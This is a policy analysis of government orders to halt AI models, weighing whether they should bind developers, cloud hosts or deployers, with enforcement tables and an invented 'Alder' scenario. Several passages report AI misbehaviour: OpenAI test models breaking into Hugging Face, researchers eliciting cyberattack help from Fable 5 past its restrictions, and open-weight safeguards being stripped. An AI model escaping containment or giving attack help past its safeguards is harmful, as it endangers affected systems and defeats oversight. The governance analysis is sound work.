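In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Indonesia blocked access to Grok on January 10, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed within the week.

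Malaysia's communications regulator had first sent notices to xAI and the social network X, which offered Grok to its users. It found their answers inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The governments then had Grok blocked by the networks that carry internet traffic, over which they have direct authority. The block cut off access to Grok and penalized xAI without requiring the company to obey an order or pay anything.

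Network blocks leave the model running on the developer's computers, and users can often get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The blocks still put pressure on the developer. In mid-January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Philippines and Malaysia restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so with conditions at the start of February. The three blocks were probably only part of the reason X changed Grok, because regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating.

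#### The US government and Anthropic

The order against Anthropic's models is the only one of the four that mainly bound users. On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Agencies including the State and Treasury departments soon announced they were dropping it.

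The reason was a contract dispute in which Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that could keep military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

The directive did not specify a fine for agencies that kept using Claude. A fine was unnecessary because the president can give agencies orders, and officials who disobey risk their jobs. Contractors risked losing military business. The directive did not require Anthropic to stop running its models, so its private customers could keep using them.

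Anthropic sued on March 9, filing in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the directive and one of the supply-chain designations. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She did not require any agency to use Claude, and observed that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using it.

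The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while the case continued, partly because it did not want to interfere with military procurement during a war. Together, the two rulings allowed civilian agencies to use Claude again but kept Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both were preliminary, and the appeals court scheduled arguments for May 19.

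Unlike an AD, the president's directive did not rest on a finding that the product was unsafe. That made it easier for Anthropic to argue that the government was punishing it for its views. An AI halt based on documented test results would be harder to challenge on that ground, whether it bound the developer or its customers.

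## Should an AI halt bind developers, cloud hosts or deployers?

An AI halt is a binding government order to stop running, offering or using a specified AI model. An airline that receives an AD has the aircraft, but a company that receives an AI halt may have no machines to switch off, because the model runs on someone else's computers. Each party's options depend on who holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and whose machines run them.

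### Who can switch the model off?

| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | How quickly | Who knows it is running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer serves it | The developer, for everyone; a deployer, for itself | Within hours | The developer and its direct customers |
| Another company's cloud serves it | The cloud host, and usually the developer; a deployer, for itself | Within hours, if the host cooperates | The host, its customers and usually the developer |
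| Open-weight model on rented computers | The deployer; the cloud host, by closing the account | Almost at once, but a replacement may take months | The deployer; the host sees heavy computing but usually not which model |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's own machines | The deployer | Same | The deployer, if anyone |

The best evidence on hosted models comes from June 12, 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The developer therefore needed less than five hours, while airlines with A320s had almost 32 hours and needed a mechanic at every aircraft.

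Other companies also sold access to Fable. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (State of AI, 2026) reports that it disappeared at once from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and from the coding tool GitHub Copilot, and that running sessions began to fail. The hosts evidently complied. A host that had a copy of the weights and refused would have been a bigger problem. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early guide to pulling back a model after release, advises developers to keep control of access and to take care where partners can reach the weights.

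The developer of an open-weight model cannot halt copies that run on other companies' computers. Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on an American service provider's computers. These models power an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no customer account to close. Airbnb could shut the models down, and its service provider could cut off the computers.

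Even the deployer may not know which model it is running. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) warn that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. A company that buys such a product could unknowingly be using a halted model.

### The case for binding developers

Developers are easy to find. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms building the most advanced systems. A single order to one of these firms can stop a hosted model for every customer, whereas the FAA had to reach every operator of the A320.

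A developer can also do more than switch a model off. O'Brien and colleagues describe how it could ban particular users, limit requests per hour, filter outputs, forbid high-stakes uses, or shut the model down. In one of their scenarios, the developer restricts access for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services. But these measures work only if the developer has prepared them. The June directive covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

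The developer is usually also the only party that can repair a hosted model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, arise in training, and that users can seldom detect or correct them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a study of how law makes dangerous systems stoppable, describes how Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the bypass officials had worried about, then restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Anthropic did all of this work itself, whereas aviation divides it between the manufacturer and the operator.

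The obvious weakness is that a developer can't recall weights that others have downloaded, as with DeepSeek's R1. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their measures are largely unenforceable for open models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that most plans for a halt need limits on open release, because the spread of weights could make control impossible. Such limits are sensible for future models but don't affect copies already in circulation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats responsibility for harmful modifications after release as unsettled.

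It is now much less safe to assume that open-weight models are weaker and that the models worth halting will therefore be on their developers' computers. The House committees cite an American developer's finding in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards.

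Developers also don't always know what their models are doing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that they know a model's limitations but not how customers will use it. They can lose track even of the copies they run themselves. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and according to Perez, OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own test.

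#### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base regulation on the company rather than the model. Their sample rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. They object to rules triggered by training computation, like California's vetoed SB 1047. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Rules about single models also miss dangers from many small models working together, or from a company that lets a rival steal its methods.

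They were writing about preventive regulation and didn't discuss orders to stop a model already in use. For an AI halt, their argument is most useful for deciding who must be able to stop. A law could require every company above the spending threshold to maintain the ability to stop everything it runs, including models it uses only internally.

Halting all of a company's models over a problem with one would be like grounding an airline's whole fleet over one aircraft type. But if the order covers only one named model, the company could release a near-copy under another name the next day. The order should probably bind the company and cover both the named model and anything derived from it.

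The spending threshold would also leave out nearly every business that only adapts or runs an open-weight model. These businesses are numerous and small compared with the leading developers, so it makes sense to exclude them from preventive rules. Excluding them from a halt makes much less sense, since they may be the only ones able to stop their copies.

### What can a cloud host see?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for giving legal duties to companies that rent out computing power. These companies could protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. The paper compares them to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding. Large cloud hosts are relatively few, each serves many AI companies, and they physically control the machines.

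Their assessment of what hosts could do was uneven:

| Task | Feasibility in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| Close a customer's account | Highly feasible, and already common |
| Estimate how much computing a large job uses | Feasible |
| Recognize large-scale training or running of AI models | Likely feasible |
| Cut off service wherever customers run one particular model | Not possible without looking at customers' code or data |

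An AI halt applies to a named model, so the last row matters most. A host ordered to stop a certain model can't readily find which of its customers run it. If the regulator names a customer, the host can close the account, but this could also take down the customer's website, payments and anything else running there. Heim and colleagues thought hosts might become able to target particular models "with some technical effort." Their proposals also focus on customers that use enormous amounts of computing power, and a modified open-weight model answering support questions might use too little to stand out.

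These limits apply to hosts that rent out bare computers. Heim and colleagues mostly did not cover services that sell access to a ready-made model. A host that sells access to Fable 5 this way knows which model it is serving and which accounts are paying for it.

Such a host may also learn about a model's flaws before the government does. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites media reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to give information about cyberattacks despite its restrictions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials the day before the directive. Regulators would be unwise to rely on hosts for such warnings, because a host has commercial reasons to protect a popular model and to complain about a competitor's.

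The strongest argument against binding hosts is privacy. If they had to find every copy of a halted model, they would have to inspect the code and data of hospitals, banks and law firms that had done nothing wrong. Some customers would move to hosts in other countries, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted governments to adopt such rules together. A narrower duty to cut off an identified customer when ordered would avoid most of these problems, but the regulator would have to find the customer first.

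That narrower duty would still help against deployers who will never obey an order. The House committees describe breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No regulator could expect such a person to comply with a halt, but a host can shut off any computers the attacker is renting from it.

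### Deployers, and what it costs them to stop

A deployer knows what the model does in its business and what will happen when the model stops. Perez notes that banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter harm from AI before the developer does. If a deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, a halt can stop that copy only if it binds the deployer.

The first difficulty is the number of deployers. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticize a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for many uses of AI. On their reading, a small firm that posted a job advertisement on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees it. A halt would require much less of deployers. They would have to stop using one model, but they wouldn't have to assess its risks or understand why it is dangerous. The regulator would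 still have to reach thousands of companies, including some that don't know the model is inside software they bought. There may also be several deployers in a chain, each building on the previous one's product.

Deployers also depend more on their suppliers than airlines do. An airline employs engineers who can inspect an aircraft and argue with the manufacturer. Perez points out that a deployer can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's account of it.

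The House committees write that replacing an open-weight model and its derivatives "can take months of work." *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports a much larger estimate, the committees' warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committee chairmen's foreword ties that experience to the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment Congress paid to replace through a $5 billion program. Deleting a model doesn't require crews to replace physical equipment, so months is probably the better guide, although the chairmen want companies to avoid Chinese models and have reason to emphasize the difficulty. The cost will also vary a lot. A company can replace an assistant that answers booking questions with human staff for a while, at some expense, but it may have no quick substitute for a model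 that it has built into its own product and tested with customers for a year.

Some deployers can't safely stop at once. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths, and they recommend agreeing on fallbacks with customers in advance. Compliance times, which ADs already use, could partly solve this problem. An order could require most deployers to stop immediately and give an ambulance service a week to return to its older software. This would work only if the model's danger allowed a week's delay. If the model is helping attackers get into hospital networks, for example, letting a hospital run it for another week may not make the hospital any safer.

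### Who "operates" a model?

Aviation's definition of "operate" includes causing or authorizing the use of an aircraft, and a definition that broad would cover too many parties in AI law. Suppose a bank sends questions to a model that its developer serves from a rented data center. The bank uses the model, the developer runs it and authorizes the bank to use it, and the data center's owner authorizes the use of its computers, perhaps without knowing what they are running. All three could be operators, and so could the bank clerk who typed the question. Aviation avoids this problem because people don't think of passengers as operating an airliner, even though passengers use it in the everyday sense.

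The bank is in some ways closer to a customer who charters an aircraft with its crew. The customer chooses the destination and can cancel the trip, but doesn't have the aircraft and can't stop other customers from flying in it. In this comparison, the developer is both the manufacturer and the airline.

The best reason for binding airlines was that they control whether an aircraft makes its next flight. The developer or cloud host has equivalent control over a hosted model, while the deployer has it over an open-weight model that it has loaded onto its own or rented computers. An AI law based on the principle behind part 39 would therefore bind different kinds of company depending on how the model is run. A law that simply substituted "deployer" for "airline" would often bind a company that doesn't control whether the model runs.

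AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make this harder because two companies may each run half of the system. A travel agent of this kind might consist of a program on the deployer's server that books hotels and a model on the developer's server that tells the program what to do. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt such a system:

- the model's generation of new output, which the developer usually controls;
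- the program's connections to tools and services, usually under the deployer;
- the server that runs the program, under the deployer or its cloud host;
- the servers that run the model, usually under the developer;
- the processors beneath them, where a chip maker or regulator might have some control;
- the electricity supply.

If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the deployer stops the program, the model remains available to everyone else. Neither step cancels a hotel booking the agent has already made.

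Legal definitions can make the mismatch worse. Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that role for the modified system. Perez objects that this can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that software companies have shifted risk management onto their users, which can fail when one party is responsible and another has practical control. One remedy, from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to register who holds each layer of a system, from the computers to the records of what it did. Being listed as the owner of the finished system would not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control.

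For a halt, it would be clearer to avoid the word "operate" and give separate meanings to the three things the order prohibits:

| Prohibited act | Who does it | What that party must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the model | Whoever loads the weights onto computers and controls the software there | Shut the model down |
| Offering the model | Whoever gives others access to it or lets them download it | Close the access or remove the download |
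| Using the model | Whoever sends it requests or builds it into a product | Stop the requests and switch to a fallback |

On these definitions, Airbnb both runs and uses its version of Qwen. Its service provider does neither, like a bank that leases an airliner to an airline. The provider would have to act once it received an order about Airbnb. If Amazon had the weights of Fable 5 on its machines, it both ran and offered the model. Otherwise, it only offered it. An office worker who asks a chatbot to shorten an email is also using a model, so the law would need to restrict the third duty to organizations.

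### One party, several, or all of them?

The simplest law would bind a single party. Officials would know whom to call, and that party could not blame anyone else. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026 and not enacted, comes close to this. According to Perez, it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the company that operates the technology to shut it down, but would not apply to companies that only supply computing power.

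A halt order that binds only developers would miss downloaded copies, and one that binds only cloud hosts would miss copies on deployers' own machines. An order that binds only deployers would require every customer of a hosted model to comply, even though the developer could stop it for all of them in an evening. People who want to keep using a halted model would also have a reason to move it to whichever arrangement the law leaves out.

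Perez argues for a layered duty, under which each party must be able to stop the part it controls and must do so when ordered. The government could also give emergency orders to computing providers and model hosts. Each order would identify the activity, limit disruption to other customers, and expire soon unless the government showed that it was still necessary. The evidence for the layered duty is suggestive. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening involved no stop. Among cases involving physical harm or an AI agent, those where a stop was possible but absent mostly lacked the technical ability to stop, and less often the legal authority. Incident reports are an uneven sample, but a law that only gave officials the power to issue orders would not have supplied that technical ability.

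The most serious objection to layers is that somebody has to coordinate them. The companies may be in different countries, and each may assume that another has already acted. The sequence matters too, since cutting the power first can destroy the logs that investigators need. Perez would require a plan, made before deployment, that binds every company needed for a halt. This is realistic for a bank that buys a model from one supplier and computing power from another, but hard to imagine for an open-weight model whose developer has never heard of the deployer. In that case, the plan could cover only the deployer and its host.

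The law could instead make all the parties jointly responsible for the whole halt. A company could not then excuse itself by blaming a supplier, as the flight school Ace blamed its repair station. But Ace could have read its own maintenance records, whereas a cloud host often can't tell which model a customer is running, and a deployer can't make the developer switch a model off. Punishing them for a failed halt would be unfair and would push hosts toward inspecting everyone's data or refusing customers they don't know well. Joint responsibility is easier to defend where two companies share control. If a developer and a cloud host can each shut down the same hosted model and the law binds both, neither can wait for the other to act.

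It therefore seems best to bind all three, with most of the duty on whoever runs the model. For hosted models, orders to the developer and the host would achieve nearly all of the halt, and deployers would mainly need a fallback and a ban on switching to another copy. For open-weight models, the deployer would have to bear the main duty, as an airline does, and its cloud host would cut off the computers if it refused. If the deployer uses its own machines, the law can still bind it as firmly as an airline, but no host could cut it off, and no developer or host would be able to notice if it kept running the model.

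## How could an AI halt be enforced across developers, cloud hosts and deployers?

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on an AI model, or the model's release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order after only a preliminary determination.

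The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on July 23. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

Officials have to enforce a halt, whichever law authorizes it. The FAA has a tool for each step of enforcement, but AI regulators have few of these tools.

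| Step | What aviation relies on | Closest equivalent for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify those bound | The aircraft register | Customer lists that developers and cloud hosts keep |
| Find the copies | Registration marks and serial numbers | Account records for hosted models, little for downloaded ones |
| Verify that they stopped | AD status lists, signed work entries, inspections | Server logs, test requests, the first outside auditors |
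| Penalize violations | Fines per flight, grounding | EU fines on providers, and US fines mainly for reporting failures |
| Approve exceptions | AMOCs and special flight permits | No standing procedure |

### Who has to report a dangerous incident?

A regulator has to know about a danger before it can order a halt. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all require some developers to report incidents, but with different triggers and deadlines.

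| Law | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Accounts differ (see below) | 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
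| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Little effect before December 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of frontier models | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Bill |

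The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports the California deadlines, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports New York's. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the incidents that SB 53 covers: tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materializes, loss of control, and a model's deliberate evasion of safeguards.

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a description in which New York's 72 hours begin once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. That would repeat the weakness of the FAA's section 21.3, under which a manufacturer that investigates slowly or reaches the wrong conclusion has nothing to report. Lawmakers amended the New York act afterward, and summaries of the final wording disagree. The FRONTIER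 Act's "reasonable belief" trigger is stricter, because a developer could not avoid reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished.

No trigger helps if the developer doesn't know about the incident, as OpenAI didn't at first when its models broke into Hugging Face. None of the American laws requires a cloud host or deployer to report incidents it sees. New York will accept reports from the public, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, so a victim could alert the state without waiting for the developer. Airlines have to report serious faults, and a similar duty on large cloud hosts and deployers would close much of this gap.

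Other users also get no warning from reports filed in California. The California Legislature's SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish only anonymized annual totals, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). A hospital that uses the same model might therefore learn nothing until the regulator or developer decides to tell it.

#### Could federal law replace the state rules?

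In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 still applies unless Congress or a court overrides it.

Congress has considered limiting state AI rules. A draft from June 2026 would restrict them for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which has no such time limit, would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers regarding disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

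States could still regulate how deployers use AI, as long as they put no new duties on developers. So California might be able to order businesses there to stop using a halted model, which would matter because the federal order might not bind those businesses.

### Notifying the companies that must stop

Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would have to register with the Commerce Department. It would have to name three contacts and renew its registration every year, so officials would know whom to call, even outside office hours.

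The order would take effect when the developer received it. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else with "actual notice" who acts "in concert or participation" with them. An emergency AD also depends on actual notice, but it binds every operator that receives it, whether or not the operator cooperates with the manufacturer.

A cloud host that received the order and kept selling access to the model would probably be acting in concert with the developer, but a company that downloaded the weights a year ago and has never dealt with the developer probably would not. The bill extends orders to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This stops a developer from releasing a near-copy under a new name, but it does not extend the order to independent companies that run those models.

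Even if a law bound every deployer, officials would need to know who the deployers are and how to reach them. The EU plans a database of high-risk AI systems. Public authorities that use these systems must register them there, but private deployers mostly don't have to. The entries also describe finished systems rather than the models inside them, so an official looking for one halted model might not find the products that contain it.

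It would make more sense to register only the AI uses where a sudden stop or a dangerous failure could hurt people, such as hospital triage and power grid control, because a register of every business that uses AI would be huge and soon out of date. Each entry would list the underlying model. Other deployers could get a halt order from whoever sells them access, since the seller already has their contact details. Each reseller would have to pass the order on and keep proof of delivery, because a notice sent to an intermediary may not reach the operator, as can happen when the FAA writes to a bank that leases out an aircraft.

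### Finding the copies

#### Customer identification

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud hosts. In January 2024 the department proposed that American hosts verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the order as defunct.

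Customer identification would let investigators name the customer in an order, and it would make it harder for customers whose accounts were closed to open new ones. But it doesn't locate copies of a model, because a verified customer can run any model. It also works badly when a reseller stands between the host and the user.

#### Recognizing a model from its answers

Investigators can sometimes identify a model without seeing its files. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built LLMmap, a tool that sends a chatbot carefully chosen questions and identifies the model from its replies. With as few as eight questions, it distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy.

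Such a test would be an easy way to check public chatbots that might contain a halted model under another name. It would be much less useful for a tool inside a company's own network, where an investigator would need permission to ask it questions. Further training could also change the model's answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the original weights, and found that 11 of 31 gave answers that followed a different statistical pattern. If ordinary providers alter models that much for their own reasons, a mismatch is weak evidence that a suspect has stopped using the halted model.

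An investigator with access to the machine can examine the model's weights directly. A digital fingerprint of the file identifies an exact copy, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Comparing the weights themselves is slower but should still reveal a lightly modified copy.

#### Checking what the chips are doing

Cloud hosts usually can't tell which model a customer is running, but researchers have proposed ways to learn more from the hardware. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could later check whether those snapshots fit the developer's account of what it had trained.

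That proposal is about training, but a halt mostly concerns finished models. Some current chips can produce a signed statement of the software loaded on them, which is more directly useful for a halt. A cloud host could use these statements to show that particular machines now run a permitted model. The statements can't show that no other machine is running the halted model, so a regulator would also need a reliable list of the company's chips.

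### Proving that a model has stopped

An inspector can read a part number on an A320's flight-control computer, but a deleted model leaves nothing to inspect. For a hosted model, the best evidence of a halt is that test requests fail. Server logs can show when the model answered its last request, and a drop in computing use then would support the logs. For a model on a deployer's own machines, the regulator would depend mostly on the deployer's records, much as the FAA depends on AD status lists.

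Outside auditors could check those records. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

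The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. But no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

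These auditors would be useful in a halt because they would already know the developer's systems. They could rehearse a shutdown and confirm a real one within hours. But their only role under the accord is to assess whether the companies' safety controls work, and the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. That leaves out almost every deployer, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services carried Anthropic's Fable 5.

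Illinois has gone further and is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the audits begin in January 2028 and that penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and up to $3 million for later ones.

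A developer that chooses and pays its auditor may choose a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers and their auditors to have a financial interest in each other, and would not let the auditor's payment depend on the result. The largest developers would also need a government-licensed organization to assess their safety measures. If that organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, which would give the government a source of warnings besides the developer.

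### An invented halt

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. A developer serves its model Alder to 3,000 deployers, and two cloud hosts sell access to another 2,000, for a total of 5,000. The developer has also published the weights, and people have downloaded them 20,000 times. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, the regulator orders everyone to stop running, offering or using Alder.

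| Party | Who notifies it | When it must stop | What it must record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | The regulator, through a registered contact | 3 p.m. Monday | When each server stopped, the last request served, which customers it told, where it keeps other copies |
| Two cloud hosts | The regulator | 3 p.m. Monday | The same, plus any accounts they closed |
| 5,000 deployers | Whoever sells them access | 9 a.m. Tuesday | Which products used Alder, when each stopped, what replaced it |
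| People running downloaded copies | The download site, their cloud host or a public notice | 24 hours after they receive notice | Where each copy ran and when they shut it down |

The developer and both hosts comply, so the 5,000 deployers lose access by Monday afternoon, some before they have read the notice. By Thursday, 4,600 have confirmed that they stopped. The regulator need not hurry to follow up with the other 400, except for any that may have switched to a downloaded copy.

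The downloaded copies take much longer to stop. After a month the regulator has found 300 running copies, 180 on rented computers and 120 on deployers' own machines. The people running 250 of them shut them down when told to, and cloud hosts close the accounts behind another 40. That leaves ten, so about 97 percent of the known copies have stopped. That is close to the 98 percent compliance the FAA found in its 2008 audit, but the FAA knew which aircraft each airline had. Many of the 20,000 downloads were probably duplicates or experiments that nobody runs anymore, but the regulator can't tell how many are still running.

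#### How the fines grow

Suppose the developer refuses and keeps serving its own 3,000 customers for ten days after the deadline. Each customer sends 2,000 requests a day at one cent per request, so the developer answers 60 million requests and earns $600,000. If the law sets a fine of $10,000 per violation, the total fine depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation.

| Unit of violation | Number of violations | Total fine |
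| --- | --- | --- |
| Each day | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each customer | 3,000 | $30 million |
| Each customer on each day | 30,000 | $300 million |
| Each request | 60 million | $600 billion |

Fining the developer by the day would leave it with a $500,000 surplus before its costs. Fining by the request would add up to more than any company could pay. It would also be harsh on small deployers, because software can send requests without anyone deciding to. If a clinic's booking assistant made 500 requests before staff noticed the halt, the clinic would owe $5 million.

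Existing penalty limits vary almost as much. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. It punishes failures such as a missing incident report or a broken safety commitment, so refusing a halt would not by itself violate it. If a court found one violation in this case, the maximum penalty would be only $400,000 more than the developer earned. New York lawmakers cut their state's limits to a tenth of the original amounts, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

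Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could fine a developer that ignored a measure under Article 93 up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or €600 million if its turnover were €20 billion. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of $10 million per violation per day, or $100 million over ten days if each day counted as one violation. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

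For companies that sell access, it seems best to count each customer on each day as a separate violation, so that the total fine grows with the number of people they expose to the model. A cap based on turnover would keep the fine payable. For deployers, counting each day is fairer than counting each request, and is closer to counting each flight in aviation, since somebody has to decide to make a flight. The FAA's experience suggests that regulators ask for only a small fraction of the maximum fine, so the maximum has to be well above what a violator could earn from the violation.

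### Exceptions

A complete ban would also stop the repairs needed to lift it, because the developer has to run the model to find the fault and test a correction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend internal use as well as public access. An order should therefore allow repairs on isolated computers without internet access, by named staff who log what they do. OpenAI's escaped test models are a good reason to require isolation. Outside researchers could work under the same conditions.

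Essential services need a different exception. Suppose 12 ambulance services use Alder to direct crews and need a week to return to their old software. The regulator could approve their accounts until the following Monday for dispatch only, much as a special flight permit allows one flight for one purpose. The developer and the two cloud hosts would have to serve these 12 deployers and refuse the other 4,988. They could do this quickly only if they had already built a way to tell the two groups apart.

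The FRONTIER Act would allow orders this specific, because they could apply to particular people, uses or means of access. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask the Secretary to cancel all or part of an order and would get an answer within 14 days, but the bill has no similar procedure for deployers. An ambulance service would have to rely on the developer or the Secretary to raise its case, whereas anyone can propose an AMOC to the FAA.

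Orders under the bill would also expire, whereas an AD stays in force until the FAA changes it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding based on current facts. This protects developers from a halt that continues because nobody reviews it. But a downloaded copy is no less dangerous when an order expires, so the Secretary might have to renew some orders for years.

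### Copies abroad

A U.S. halt order can require an American company to shut down its servers in Ireland as well as Virginia, but it can't bind a Brazilian company that runs a downloaded copy on its own machines in São Paulo. In aviation, each country handles this by issuing orders for the aircraft on its own register after the state of design shares its findings. No treaty sets up a similar procedure for AI.

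Regulators could copy part of the aviation system without a treaty. The country that discovers the danger could send others the evidence, the fix and a fingerprint of the model's weights, and each could then issue its own order. For a model sold in Europe, the Commission could use Article 93 of the EU AI Act against the provider. This would work best among governments that trust each other's tests. A government that suspected the halt was meant to help American companies might ignore it.

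### Privacy, cost and evasion

The records in the Alder example cover accounts, model versions and times, but not the text of requests. They don't require a search for every copy, which would threaten customers' privacy. A regulator that wanted to see customers' data could be required to persuade a court that it had specific grounds for suspicion.

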